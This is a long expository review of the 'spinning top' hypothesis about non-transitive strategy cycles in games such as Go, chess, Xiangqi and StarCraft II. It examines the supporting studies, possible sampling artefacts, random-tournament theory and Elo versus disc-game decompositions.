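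Deliberately losing can also create cycles at almost any height. Take a Go strategy X that doesn't resign early but that some opponent can beat. Let Y copy that opponent's moves as long as the game goes exactly as it would against X, and resign as soon as anything else happens. Let Z depart from X's moves at the first opportunity, and resign on its next turn if the game is still going. Then Y beats X, Z beats Y because Y resigns first, and X beats Z because Z resigns. This works whether X plays Black or White, so X is in a cycle of three however strong it is, as long as it isn't perfect.

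If such cycles count, the full game of Go has non-transitivity all the way up to perfect play. But Y and Z are terrible players and would normally be in much lower Nash clusters than X. A measure based on cluster size can exclude this kind of cycle, while a count of cycles through X must include it. The claim that the top is narrow is therefore more plausible for clusters, or for strategies that real players might use, than for every cycle in the game.

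The reviewer also found the construction realistic in one respect. An agent that trains against a deterministic opponent meets only the positions that opponent allows, so it can learn to win there and stay helpless everywhere else, much like Y. The next agent can then beat it by leaving those positions, and so on. None of these agents has to lose on purpose, but their skills are so narrow that the results look similar. On this reading, the theorem shows how badly learning could go in a long game if agents learned nothing general from their opponents.

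### Almost any long game will do

The same reviewer argued that the theorem undermines the link between the spinning top and what makes games interesting, because it applies to almost any game with enough moves. It applies even to a game with random results, such as one where two players take ten turns each, choosing between two moves every turn, and a coin toss decides the winner for each of the 2²⁰ possible endings.

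If both players use their first seven turns as signals, they can reach 2¹⁴, or 16,384, positions, each with 64 possible endings. The chance that at least one of these positions has the same winner in all 64 endings is about one in 560 trillion. So even though nobody designed this game to be fun, it is almost certain to be at least 7-bit communicative and to have a cycle of 128 strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues accepted that many games have extremely long cycles, but replied that long cycles are only one property of a spinning top. They added that some games, such as rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, don't have the shape. The reviewer didn't think these examples counted, because rock-paper-scissors has no sequence of moves and Kuhn poker ends after very few. The reviewer asked for a test on long games with random results, which would show whether the shape is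 related to good game design or simply results from length. The published paper doesn't include this test.

### Deterministic players

The theorem is about pure strategies, which always make the same move in the same position. The reviewer suggested that things might be very different for players who choose every legal move with at least a small probability. In a game like Go or chess, where both players see everything, a best response to such a player might always be a real improvement.

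In a game without draws or chance, a best response to an opponent that eventually tries every possible reply can't be beaten over two games with sides swapped. If one side can force a win from the start, the best response must win every time it plays that side. It must therefore have a winning answer to every reply, so it would win from that side against anyone and take at least one of the two games.

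The suggestion fails in games with draws. Suppose a player can either keep a safe draw or set a trap that wins if the opponent falls for it and loses otherwise. The trap is the best response to someone who falls for it 90% of the time, but a better opponent will avoid it and win. Chess and Tic-Tac-Toe have draws, so cycles remain possible in them even when players randomise. Where the suggestion holds, it has limited practical use, because finding an exact best response to a player who might make any move would mean finding a perfect strategy for the winning side.

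Czarnecki and colleagues defend the use of pure strategies on practical grounds. Neural network agents usually choose their moves with some randomness, but they tend to become almost deterministic as training continues. Pure strategies are therefore a reasonable model of trained agents, though less so of agents early in training. Czarnecki and colleagues list mixed strategies as an important subject for future work.

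### Where the cycles are

The theorem is too general to prove the spinning-top shape. It shows that any table of results can occur, including one in which 2ⁿ strategies are strictly ordered from best to worst with no cycles, and others shaped like an hourglass or an upside-down top. All of these patterns exist in Go among different sets of strategies, and the theorem doesn't show which of them resembles the game as a whole.

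The proof also doesn't determine how strong the strategies in the long cycle are. They can't be perfect, because each loses to another member of the cycle, but their overall strength also depends on how they do against strategies outside the cycle, which the proof can leave unspecified. Czarnecki and colleagues told the reviewers that they expected the very long cycles to occur at low transitive strength. They said they hadn't been able to prove the exact shape, so they called it a hypothesis and tested its predictions instead.

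They do offer a simple model in which something can be proved about each level. Every strategy *i* has a strength *Sᵢ*, and every pair has random terms *W* that stand for the peculiarities of that match-up. The payoff is

*f*(*i*, *j*) = *Sᵢ* − *Sⱼ* + ½(*Wᵢⱼ* − *Wⱼᵢ*).

If every random term is smaller than α/2 in size, the strengths within a Nash cluster can differ by at most α. A strategy that is stronger than another by more than α does better against every opponent, so the two can't be in the same equilibrium.

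The bulge in the middle comes from also assuming that strengths follow a bell curve. Most strategies then have middling strength, so there are more of them to form cycles with one another. The reviewer liked this model and concluded from it that a game with separate strength and match-up components will have the spinning-top shape. But the model assumes those components from the start, and we need measurements on actual games to tell whether the strategies of a long game like Go behave as if they had them.

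## The case for the shape: what sampled programs and human game records show

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning top in nine games. Eight were board games: Tic-Tac-Toe, misère Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II. Later studies used records of human games, first in chess and then in Xiangqi (Chinese chess). All the studies reported the shape, but they defined a strategy differently, from a small search program to everyone with roughly the same chess rating, which affects how strongly each result supports the shape.

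### Programs that play to win and programs that play to lose

To get a sample with an even spread of strength, Czarnecki and colleagues built 2,000 programs for each board game, using two search methods. Alpha-Beta search looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes the opponent will find the best replies. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many simulated games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that are doing well. Looking further ahead or simulating more games makes a program stronger. They made 50 versions of each setting, each with a different random seed. The seed fixes a program's random choices in advance, so each version is a pure strategy.

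| Search method | Aim | Settings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Beta, with a random move if the search can't reach the end of the game | Win | 0 to 9 moves ahead | 500 |
| Alpha-Beta, counting unfinished lines of play as draws | Win | 1 to 9 moves ahead | 450 |
| Alpha-Beta, with a random move if the search can't reach the end | Lose | 1 to 9 moves ahead | 450 |
| Alpha-Beta, counting unfinished lines as draws | Lose | 1 to 9 moves ahead | 450 |
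| Monte Carlo tree search | Win | 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations | 150 |

Programs that look zero moves ahead play at random. The 900 programs that try to lose fill the part of the shape below random play, which would otherwise be nearly empty. The sample includes Monte Carlo programs because looking nine moves ahead isn't enough to play some of the larger games well.

Every pair of programs played two games, one from each side. After deleting duplicates, Czarnecki and colleagues had about 1,000 programs left per game on average. Many of the duplicates were probably programs that count unfinished lines as draws. The search in these programs always returns a move, so the random seed has little or no effect, and 50 versions with different seeds can all play the same strategy.

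For each of the nine games, Czarnecki and colleagues plotted the size of every Nash cluster against its strength, measured by its average relative population performance against all the clusters. In every game, the largest clusters were in the middle of the strength range. In 3 × 3 Go, for example, cluster sizes dropped quickly towards both ends. The strongest clusters still had several members, which they attribute to the symmetries of the game.

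"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also fits a bell curve that can lean to one side to each plot. The curve has five adjustable numbers but always one hump, so it can't reveal a second one. The paper suggests that the quality of the fit could one day measure how closely a game matches the hypothesis, but it doesn't use the fit that way and instead judges by eye whether a plot looks like a spinning top.

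### What the comparison games rule out

The same analysis found no spinning top in rock-paper-scissors, the disc game, the Elo game, or Elo games with random noise added to the results. It also found none in Kuhn poker or Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, in which the clusters keep growing towards the top.

However, Czarnecki and colleagues made the players for these comparison games without search programs. They listed every pure strategy for rock-paper-scissors, Blotto and Kuhn poker, and drew points or ratings at random for the disc and Elo games. The board games therefore differ from the comparison games both in their rules and in how the players were made, and either difference could produce the shape. The Parity Game is some evidence that the rules matter, since it has the shape even with a complete list of strategies. The test the NeurIPS reviewer asked for,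 on long games with random results, would have helped separate the two explanations if it had used the same search programs.

The sample is suspect because it has the least variety at the two ends of the skill range, whatever the full game is like. Tic-Tac-Toe, misère Tic-Tac-Toe and 3 × 3 Hex last at most nine moves, so a program that looks nine moves ahead always searches to the end of the game. Its seed then has no effect, and all 50 versions play identically. In Tic-Tac-Toe, programs that fall back on random moves and look eight moves ahead can differ only in their opening move, which allows at most nine different strategies. When programs look fewer moves ahead, the seed determines more of their moves and the versions differ more. The same holds for the programs that try to lose.

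Perfect Tic-Tac-Toe players can still differ in their openings and replies. In the full game, all strategies that never lose would share the first cluster under the entropy rule, but the sample contains only a few of them.

The boards are also very small. The shape appears under several different kinds of rules, but extending the finding from 9 or 16 points to full-sized Go is an extrapolation.

### StarCraft II and AlphaStar's league

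For StarCraft II, the only very large game of the nine, Czarnecki and colleagues used an existing table of results between 900 agents from AlphaStar's league instead of running their own experiments. These agents covered a wide range of skill and played the full game with all three races, the factions a player can choose.

The table has the full spinning-top shape, even though no AlphaStar agent tried to lose and a sample of players who all try to win should show only the upper part. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute the lower part to the way the league grew. New agents trained to beat the earlier ones, but the earlier ones never learned to defend against the new ones. The oldest agents therefore lose to almost everyone, much as players trying to lose would. The league became wider once it included "exploiters", agents that trained to find weaknesses in others.

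Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the result shows the geometry of AlphaStar's league, not necessarily that of StarCraft II. They would expect a more even sample of weak strategies to show only an upper cone. The narrow bottom comes from the order in which the agents trained, so it is not evidence about the game. The wide middle is better evidence, because exploiters could succeed only if there were weaknesses to find, but it also depends on when and how often DeepMind's training process added exploiters.

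### A billion chess games

Search programs may have different weaknesses from people. Sanjaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chess program Stockfish was poor at imitating weak human players, even with its search depth limited to match their strength. They therefore tested the hypothesis on games between humans.

Sanjaya and colleagues collected over a billion game records from Lichess, a free chess site, and the older Free Internet Chess Server (FICS), but analyzed far fewer. Lichess hosted only a little over 120,000 games in January 2013 but as many as 10 million a month in later years, so they drew 120,000 games from each month to give every month equal weight. That makes 1.44 million games for each year's plot, or about 11.5 million for the eight years from 2013 to 2020.

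Nobody can write down what a human player would do in every position, so the study needed a substitute for strategies. Sanjaya and colleagues divided the rating scale into bands and treated each band as a single strategy. To get the payoff for band A against band B, they took four steps:

1. Find the games in which White's rating is in A and Black's is in B, and average A's results, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
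2. Do the same for games with the colours reversed.
3. If there are no games for one of the colours, use the score that the Elo formula predicts from the midpoints of the two bands. With midpoints of 1900 and 1500, for example, the prediction is about 0.82 for the stronger band.
4. Average the two numbers.

In all eight years of Lichess data, and in the FICS games from 2019, both the cluster sizes and the number of three-cycles peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 and fell off on either side. The shape remained when Sanjaya and colleagues measured strength by share of wins instead of rating. They also found that Lichess ratings differ from those of the international and US chess federations but rise with them, so converting the ratings would move the peak without changing the shape.

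### Is a rating band a strategy?

A rating band contains thousands of people who play differently, so it is closer to a mixed strategy, in which a randomly chosen member plays, than to a single strategy. Bands still give a valid payoff table, but cycles between bands are different from the cycles between individual strategies that the hypothesis describes.

Suppose chess players came in three styles that beat each other in a cycle, and each style made up a third of the players at every rating. Two players with the same rating could then have a lopsided match-up. But every rating band would contain the same mix of styles, so the good and bad match-ups would cancel out, and the table would show no cycles however strong the cycle between styles was.

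The table also has only one strategy per rating band, so the members of a cluster must have different ratings and can't all be about equally strong. If the bands were 10 points wide, for instance, a cluster of 50 bands would cover at least 500 points.

Every cycle in the table must also include an upset, in which a lower band outscores a higher one on average. This could happen because, for example, an opening trap is popular at 1500 and works especially well against players at 1550, or it could happen by chance.

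Chance could well reverse the results between neighbouring bands. If two bands are 10 points apart, the Elo formula gives the higher one an average score of about 0.03 per game. Over 100 games, luck alone typically moves the average up or down by about 0.1. Leaving draws aside, the lower band would come out ahead more than a third of the time, even if ratings predicted average results perfectly. Enough of these errors would give the table many cycles that don't exist in chess.

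The predictions used to fill gaps have the opposite effect, because they always favour the higher band and so can't produce an upset. Cycles can only appear where people have played each other, and there are more such games near the middle of the rating scale than at the ends, which could create a hump by itself. But results are also most reliable where there are many games, which should reduce false cycles in the middle. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger without testing.

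One could simulate results from ratings alone, with the same number of games for each pair of bands and the same gaps, to see whether the hump still appears. Sanjaya and colleagues don't report such a test. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) checks a different measure of non-transitivity on simulated players, who choose between rock, paper and scissors with known probabilities. The measure is above 1 when the cyclic part of the results is larger than the transitive part. It was above 1 when the players could use all three options, and at most 1 when they had only rock and scissors.

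*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* also explains that in a transitive game, results between different pairs of players carry much the same information, so ratings can fill in missing results. In a game with cycles, we can know that paper beats rock and scissors beats paper and still be unable to work out what happens between scissors and rock. A study that fills a gap with an Elo prediction therefore assumes transitivity for that pair, even though it set out to test transitivity.

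### Do cycles hold chess players back?

Most players on Lichess have ratings between 1300 and 1700, which is also where the study found the most cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they need answers to many styles before they can improve further, and that progress should be easier where there are fewer cycles. As evidence that players get stuck, they cite chess forum threads such as "Stuck at 1600 rating". They call non-transitivity "one potential cause", though in their abstract they write less cautiously that it tends to prevent progress.

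The evidence for this is weak. Ratings are relative, so when one player gains points, the opponent usually loses some. If everybody on Lichess became much better at chess, the typical rating would hardly change. New players also start at 1500, in the middle of the supposed trap. We would expect a large group around that number in any game, with or without cycles, and a larger group will also write more forum posts about being stuck.

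The study compares two plots and doesn't follow anyone over time. A better test would track individual players to see whether their progress slows between ratings of 1300 and 1700 and speeds up again above 1700, as the explanation implies. It could also check whether players who learn a wider variety of openings get from 1300 to 1700 faster, since Sanjaya and colleagues recommend this to players who are stuck.

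### What a population of 50 means in the chess study

Sanjaya and colleagues also used their table to simulate learning with a population. The population starts as the *k* weakest bands. Each step removes the oldest member and adds a band from outside that beats the current members on average. If several bands qualify, the weakest is added, which makes the test harsh because progress is as slow as the rule allows.

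With a population of 50 or more, the procedure converged on the 2019 and 2020 Lichess data and the 2019 FICS data. Sanjaya and colleagues explain this number by the size of the Nash clusters, which are never much larger than 50. A population of that size can cover a whole cluster and so avoid cycling within it. They add that the match isn't exact, because covering one cluster guarantees only that the next addition will be from a higher one and doesn't guarantee anything about later steps.

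They regard this result as even stronger evidence for the spinning top, but it comes from the same table as the cluster sizes, so any errors in the table affect both. A large population would also help if the cycles were only noise, because a weaker band can replace a neighbour by beating it through luck, whereas luck largely averages out over 50 opponents. The procedure picks from a list of existing rating bands and doesn't train any chess players, so the number 50 depends on how finely the study divided the rating scale and isn't an estimate of how many opponents a chess program needs to train against.

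### Xiangqi

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied nearly the same method to Xiangqi. Their paper is mostly about a program that learns the game from a population of opponents, and they analyzed human games to motivate that work. They took over 10,000 games from PlayOK, an online board and card game site, sorted the players into rating bands and filled gaps with Elo predictions. The largest clusters were at middling ratings, and three-cycles were most numerous among bands with average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

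The method is the same, so the problems with rating bands apply here too, and there is much less data. Just 50 bands would make 1,225 pairs, so 10,000 games would average about eight per pair, or four for each assignment of colours. Players also mostly meet opponents of similar strength, so many pairs would have no games.

The formula for filling gaps also seems to contain a mistake. It should use the midpoint of each band, which is half the sum of the band's upper and lower limits. Li and colleagues print half the difference instead, both in the text and in the algorithm description. If the bands were equally wide and the program followed the printed formula, it would have treated every missing match-up as a draw. These draws could make clusters larger without any cycling. This may only be a printing error, but the published description doesn't show which formula the program used.

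Li and colleagues also report a cycle between three successive Xiangqi programs from self-play training. This would be more direct evidence than rating bands, because each program is a specific player. They state that the black program beats red with probability 0.62, red beats blue with 0.54, and red beats black with 0.63. The first and last can't both be true. In the last, they presumably meant that blue beats black, which would complete the cycle.

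Even then, red's win over blue is doubtful. Each pair played at least 100 games, and a fair coin comes up heads 54 or more times in 100 about 24% of the time. If red and blue played close to the minimum, they could easily be equal, or blue could be slightly better. Even if the cycle is real, it shows only that Xiangqi isn't fully transitive among these programs, which is a much weaker claim than that the game has a spinning-top shape.

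### Individual players

Treating each person as a separate strategy avoids mixing styles within a rating band, but it requires people who have played each other many times. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) had enough data for this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, which used 4.7 million Lichess games between more than 40,000 players from August 2019 to May 2020, and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games between about 20,000 players. Two of the three authors also worked on the 2020 spinning-top paper.

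Their method splits a game into disc games, and they prove that at most one of these can be transitive. They call the whole game transitive if its largest disc game is. Because this tests only the largest disc game, a game that passes can still contain many cycles.

Among pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main pattern was fully transitive. It was already strongly transitive with a minimum of 60 or 70 games. The paper explains that the method finds a fully transitive game once the estimated win rates are accurate enough, which fits the suspicion that some apparent cycles in sparser chess data are noise. But a stricter minimum also changes which players are included, so accuracy may not be the only reason.

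The StarCraft II results were less clearly transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Bertrand and colleagues pooled each player's games regardless of race, which could hide some cycles, as pooling players into rating bands can.

Bertrand and colleagues found that chess was mostly transitive, but they used only games in which players rated at least 2400 met players rated at least 2200, because such players meet each other more often. The spinning top is narrow at that level, so the hypothesis predicts a mostly transitive result, and the finding is consistent with the hump that Sanjaya and colleagues found. Testing the wide part directly would require the same analysis of players rated around 1500 who have played each other dozens of times.

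Bertrand and colleagues also applied their method to the tables from the 2020 experiments. The main pattern was transitive for Go and AlphaStar's league, and cyclic for Blotto and Kuhn poker. This supports the hypothesis's claim about height. It doesn't show whether the remaining cycles are at middle skill levels, because the method describes each table as a whole.

### Contests between language models

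Similar problems come up in comparing language models. Developers often give two models the same instructions and ask a third which answer is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats this as a game in which the models are the players and a strategy is a way of answering. The judge's verdicts can form cycles, and when they do, a model's score against one fixed opponent isn't a reliable guide to its rank.

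*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a round-robin tournament as a remedy, in which every model plays every other. Because this takes many matches when there are many models, the paper also proposes a tournament with fewer matches, based on the Swiss system used in chess, which pairs players with similar scores.

The rules of chess determine who won, but here a judge decides, and its judgments may be a source of these cycles. If the judge gives more weight to accuracy in one comparison and to style in the next, its verdicts can form a cycle even if the answers have a clear order. A plot of cycles against strength for language models might therefore change shape with a different judge, even if the models stayed the same.

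## The case against: sampling effects, and games that are mostly transitive

The spinning-top shape may come from how researchers choose and compare strategies rather than from the games themselves. A separate objection is that, even if the measurements are correct, real games are mostly transitive, which would make the wide middle less important than it looks.

### Would random results look the same?

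A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues asked whether a table of random winners would produce the same bell curve. If a coin flip decided every match-up, no strategy would really be better than another, but some would still win more often by luck. A plot of how many strategies have each number of wins would be bell-shaped.

For counts of three-cycles, part of the shape is indeed unavoidable. A strategy with *w* wins and *l* losses has only *w* × *l* pairs of opponents, one it beats and one that beats it, with which it could form a cycle. When coin flips decide the other results, half of these pairs complete a cycle, so the average is *wl*/2. With 1,001 strategies and no draws, the numbers are:

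| Wins | Losses | Most cycles possible | Average with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random table would show almost none of this hump, though. If coin flips decided each strategy's 1,000 games, nearly all strategies would have between 450 and 550 wins. At either limit, *wl*/2 is 123,750, only 1% below the peak. On an axis from no wins to all wins, the points would form a small clump at the top of the curve. The whole hump appears only if some strategies nearly always win and others nearly always lose.

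So the reviewer's guess is wrong for purely random tables, but a milder version of the worry remains. In any game whose table contains strong and weak strategies and a fair number of upsets, the count of three-cycles will bulge in the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues plot these raw counts. Dividing each strategy's count by *w* × *l* removes the unavoidable part and gives the share of eligible pairs that complete a cycle, which is 50% at every level when coin flips decide the results. If this share also falls towards the top, the game narrows more than the win totals alone would cause.

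### Random tournaments are widest at the top

Nash clusters behave very differently. *Optimal strategies for random tournament games* (Reeves and Fisher, 1995) studies how many strategies the equilibrium uses when coin flips decide every match-up. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) proves a more general theorem that also covers payoffs drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The equilibrium's support, the set of strategies it uses, always has an odd number of strategies, and every set of odd size is equally likely to be the support. A game with *n* strategies has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, so each has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

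With three strategies, for example, the four such subsets are each strategy alone and all three together, so the equilibrium should use all three a quarter of the time. It does, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles and the other six have an outright winner.

The proof finds the probability that a particular set of *k* strategies is the support, where *k* is odd. Two things have to happen.

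- The game among the *k* strategies must have an equilibrium that uses them all. A symmetric zero-sum table of odd size always has a list of weights, some of them possibly negative, against which every strategy scores exactly zero. If we reverse all the results between one group of strategies and the rest, the weights in that group change sign. In a random table, this reversal doesn't affect the probabilities, so all patterns of signs are equally likely. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ patterns if we count a pattern and its exact opposite as one, and only one of them gives every weight the same sign. The probability is therefore 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.
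- None of the other *n* − *k* strategies may gain against this mixture. Each is as likely to score above zero as below it, so the probability is 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Multiplying the two gives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, whichever set we started with.

Most subsets contain about half of the strategies, and the average support is exactly *n*/2. The first cluster doesn't depend on the results among the remaining strategies, so in a random tournament those results are still coin flips. The second cluster therefore takes about half of what remains. With 1,001 strategies, the first four clusters have about 500, 250, 125 and 63 members. This shape is an upside-down cone, widest at the top, so pure chance would not produce the cluster plots of the board games.

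### The Random Game of Skill

Czarnecki and colleagues had their own answer to the reviewer in an appendix. Their Random Game of Skill, which they also use to study training, is the model that adds random match-up terms to strengths. They simulated it with 1,000 strategies, drawing every strength and match-up term from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With these settings, the weaker of two strategies wins about 15% of the time. The simulated game has the spinning-top shape, whether measured by cycle count or cluster size.

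The top also narrows more than the limit on three-cycles requires. Under the payoff formula, a strategy of average strength is in about 38,500 three-cycles, which is 15% of its eligible pairs. A strategy two standard deviations above average is in about 4,500, or 9% of its eligible pairs.

The theorem about this model limits the range of strengths within a cluster to α, provided every match-up term is smaller than α/2. But with about a million match-up terms, the largest is typically close to 5, so α must be about 10. The strengths of 1,000 strategies usually span only about 6.5, so the theorem would allow all of them to be in one cluster. The evidence for the shape in this model so far comes from the simulation.

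Even the simulation depends on how the strengths are distributed. Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated "noisy Elo games", with ratings spread evenly between 0 and 2,000 and random noise added to the win probabilities. They list these games as lacking the spinning-top shape because the clusters grow considerably along the strength axis. Brandl's theorem may explain this, since more noise makes a table more like a random tournament, which is widest at the top. The noisy Elo games also limit how much a large rating gap can matter, so the even spread of ratings isn't the only difference between the two models. But they show that a mixture of skill and noise isn't enough to produce a spinning top.

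Czarnecki and colleagues offer the Random Game of Skill as a simple model of real games. But a critic can reply that it has no rules, moves or playing styles, so finding the same shape in Go may show only that the sampled programs had a bell-shaped spread of strength and some unpredictable match-ups.

### How the sample can create the shape

The number of strategies sampled at each level limits how wide the shape can be there. Suppose the match-up terms are small enough that clusters can contain only strategies of similar strength. If the sample has 300 strategies in a narrow band around the middle and 10 in a band of the same width at the top, the top cluster can have at most 10 members, whatever the game is like. A sample with most strategies near the top and bottom could make the same game look like an hourglass.

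Removing duplicates makes the crowding in the middle worse. It keeps only one of fifty strong programs that play identically, but keeps both of two mediocre programs that differ in a single result out of a thousand.

The maximum-entropy rule can widen the middle as well as the top, because mediocre programs that draw with one another can also end up in the same cluster.

Noisy results can also distort the picture. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) warn in *The Network HHD* that uncertainty in the data is easy to mistake for non-transitivity, and they show that filling in missing results at random overstates non-transitivity. The board-game tables have no noise, because two deterministic programs always produce the same result. But in Kuhn poker, one of the comparison games, Czarnecki and colleagues averaged 100 simulations for each pair of strategies. A player wins or loses one or two chips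 per hand, so these averages are typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 chips. An error that size can reverse a close match-up and may explain part of the difference between Kuhn poker and the board games.

### Why similar strategies form hierarchies

A sample can also hide cycles if its strategies are too similar. The disc game shows how. Let *D*(*v*, *w*) be the payoff to *v* against *w*, and consider strategies close to some point *z*, which we can write as *z* + *a* and *z* + *b*. The payoff between them is

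*D*(*z* + *a*, *z* + *b*) = *D*(*z*, *b*) − *D*(*z*, *a*) + *D*(*a*, *b*).

The first two terms are a difference between two ratings, and only the last term can create cycles. If *z* is at distance 1 from the centre and all the strategies are within 0.1 of *z*, their ratings can differ by up to 0.2, while the last term is never more than 0.01. Halving the strategies' distances from *z* halves the rating gaps but divides the last term by four. As the strategies become more similar, the ratings determine almost every result, even though the full disc game is entirely cyclic.

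*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) proves this for a large class of games. If payoffs change smoothly with the strategies' traits, the probability that a sample contains no cycles approaches 1 as the strategies become more alike. The exception is a group of strategies around a point where small changes bring no advantage, such as the centre of the disc. There *z* is zero, only *D*(*a*, *b*) is left, and the strategies can form cycles however close together they are.

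The theorem doesn't apply directly to deterministic programs, because changing one move can turn a win into a loss. It applies better to win probabilities, especially between players who choose their moves with some randomness. In that case, a researcher who sampled agents from one short stretch of a training run might find a clear ranking in a game that has many cycles.

### A control experiment

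Three changes to the 2020 experiment would help to separate the game from the sample:

1. Run the reviewer's test on random games, using the same search programs, game length and number of moves per turn as for the board games.
2. Keep the same number of distinct strategies at every level of strength, so that the middle isn't more crowded than the ends.
3. Make comparison tables by swapping results between pairs that have about the same gap in strength, regardless of how strong they are. Upsets remain just as common for each gap, but any tendency for them to become rarer towards the top disappears.

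If a real game had a clearly narrower top than its swapped tables, crowding could not explain the difference. If random games had equally narrow tops, the shape would have little to do with what makes a game interesting. The 2020 paper reports no such control.

### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Whether real games are mostly transitive depends on how we measure the transitive part. Strang and colleagues use the Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition, which splits a table of results into a part that ratings explain and a remainder. They apply it to the log-odds of each match-up, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of winning. The log-odds are zero for an even match and positive for the favourite.

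If everyone plays everyone, a player's rating is the average of their log-odds of winning against each player, counting zero for the player against themselves. The transitive part of each match-up is the difference between the two players' ratings. The remainder is the cyclic part, in which each player's log-odds sum to zero. Summed over all match-ups, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so each part has a definite share of the total.

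Ratings can explain very little of a random table, because a table for 1,000 players contains 499,500 match-ups and the ratings provide only 999 independent numbers. The transitive share of a random table this size averages about 0.2%, compared with about 80% in the Random Game of Skill. A large transitive share in a real game is therefore evidence of real differences in strength.

Strang and colleagues also relate the split to the correlation, ρ, between how well A does against B and how well A does against C. This correlation is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help to predict the other, and ½ if ratings explain everything. The cyclic share in a large complete table averages about 1 − 2ρ. In the Random Game of Skill, ρ is 0.4, which gives the remaining 20%.

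### Transitive but not additive

The weakness of this split is that a game with no cycles can have a large "cyclic" part. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of such games with three players. In one of them, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 99% of the time, so the order is clearly 1, 2, 3.

Elo nevertheless ranks player 2 first. If all pairs play equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted wins equal their actual wins, so whoever wins more games overall gets the higher rating. Over one game against each opponent, player 1 averages 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 wins and player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.99 = 1.44. Player 2 ends about 89 points ahead on the chess scale, which implies that player 1 has a 37% chance of beating player 2, when the true chance is 55%. Elo ranks player 2 above player 1 whenever player 2 beats player 3 more than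 65% of the time.

The Helmholtz-Hodge ratings are also in the wrong order, at 0.13 for player 1, 1.46 for player 2 and −1.60 for player 3. The cyclic part is 33.2% of the total, although the game has no cycle. Cebra and Strang prove that three players can't form a cycle if the cyclic part is at most one third, so this example is just below that limit.

The ranking can even depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that if no set of ratings fits the results exactly, the final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. In their example, the three players' abilities stay the same and only the schedule changes. If players 1 and 2 play only player 3, player 2 ends up about 760 points above player 1. If players 2 and 3 play only player 1, player 1 ends up about 35 points above player 2.

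### The disc decomposition

Bertrand and colleagues avoid these problems by not requiring the transitive part to follow from one rating per player. They convert the win probabilities to log-odds and write the resulting table as a sum of disc games, largest first. A table for *n* players needs at most *n*/2 disc games.

A disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, except in borderline cases. Suppose we go anticlockwise around the centre from one player's point to the next. If every step is less than half a turn, each player beats the next and the last beats the first, so there is a cycle through all the players. If one step is more than half a turn, all the points lie on one side of a line through the centre. If we start from the player just after that step, each player beats everyone who comes later, so there are no cycles.

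These labels can exaggerate small differences between games. A game with 999 players between 0° and 60° and one more at 210° is fully cyclic, but removing the player at 210° makes it fully transitive, because every three-cycle includes that player.

At most one of the disc games in the sum can be transitive. In a transitive disc game, we can rotate the axes so that every player's second coordinate is positive. If two of the games were transitive, we could do this for both. Multiplying each player's two second coordinates and adding up the products would then give a positive total. But the decomposition makes the coordinates of different disc games orthogonal, so this total must be zero.

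For a transitive disc game, Bertrand and colleagues turn each player's two coordinates into a strength *s* and a consistency *c*. The log-odds that player *i* beats player *j* are then

*cᵢcⱼ*(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*).

The stronger player is always the favourite, and the two players' consistencies determine by how much. A more consistent player beats weaker opponents more often but also loses to stronger ones more often. Elo is the special case in which everyone is equally consistent. In the three-player example, strengths of 2.01, 1.40 and 0 with consistencies of 0.1, 3.29 and 1 reproduce all the results. Player 1 is the strongest but very inconsistent, which is why Elo underrates them.

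### Results by game

Bertrand and colleagues tested the method by hiding 20% of the results in a table and predicting them from the rest. They used the tables from the 2020 spinning-top paper and records of human games.

| Data | Largest disc game | Predictions of hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| Go and AlphaStar's league | Transitive | Smaller gains over Elo than in Blotto or Kuhn poker |
| Blotto and Kuhn poker | Cyclic | Larger gains over Elo |
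| Connect Four and 4 × 4 Quoridor | Not stated | No gain from adding more disc games, for unknown reasons |
| StarCraft II tournaments | Less transitive than in chess | Can be better than Elo, but by less than in the 2020 tables |

On the StarCraft II data, the second number per player, consistency, made the model fit noise, so Bertrand and colleagues had to add a penalty that kept the consistencies close to 1. They suggest the gains were modest because the table was incomplete and possibly noisy.

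Bertrand and colleagues' results support the "not additive" half of their title, since a second number per player often improves predictions. The "transitive" half rests on the largest disc game alone, which can leave out a lot. In a test on artificial tables, they mixed an Elo game and a cyclic disc game, with weights of 75% and 25%. Elo's predicted win probabilities were typically off by about 10 percentage points, and a single disc game did hardly any better. Adding a second disc game reduced the typical error to under 3 points.

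### Can a mostly transitive game have a wide middle?

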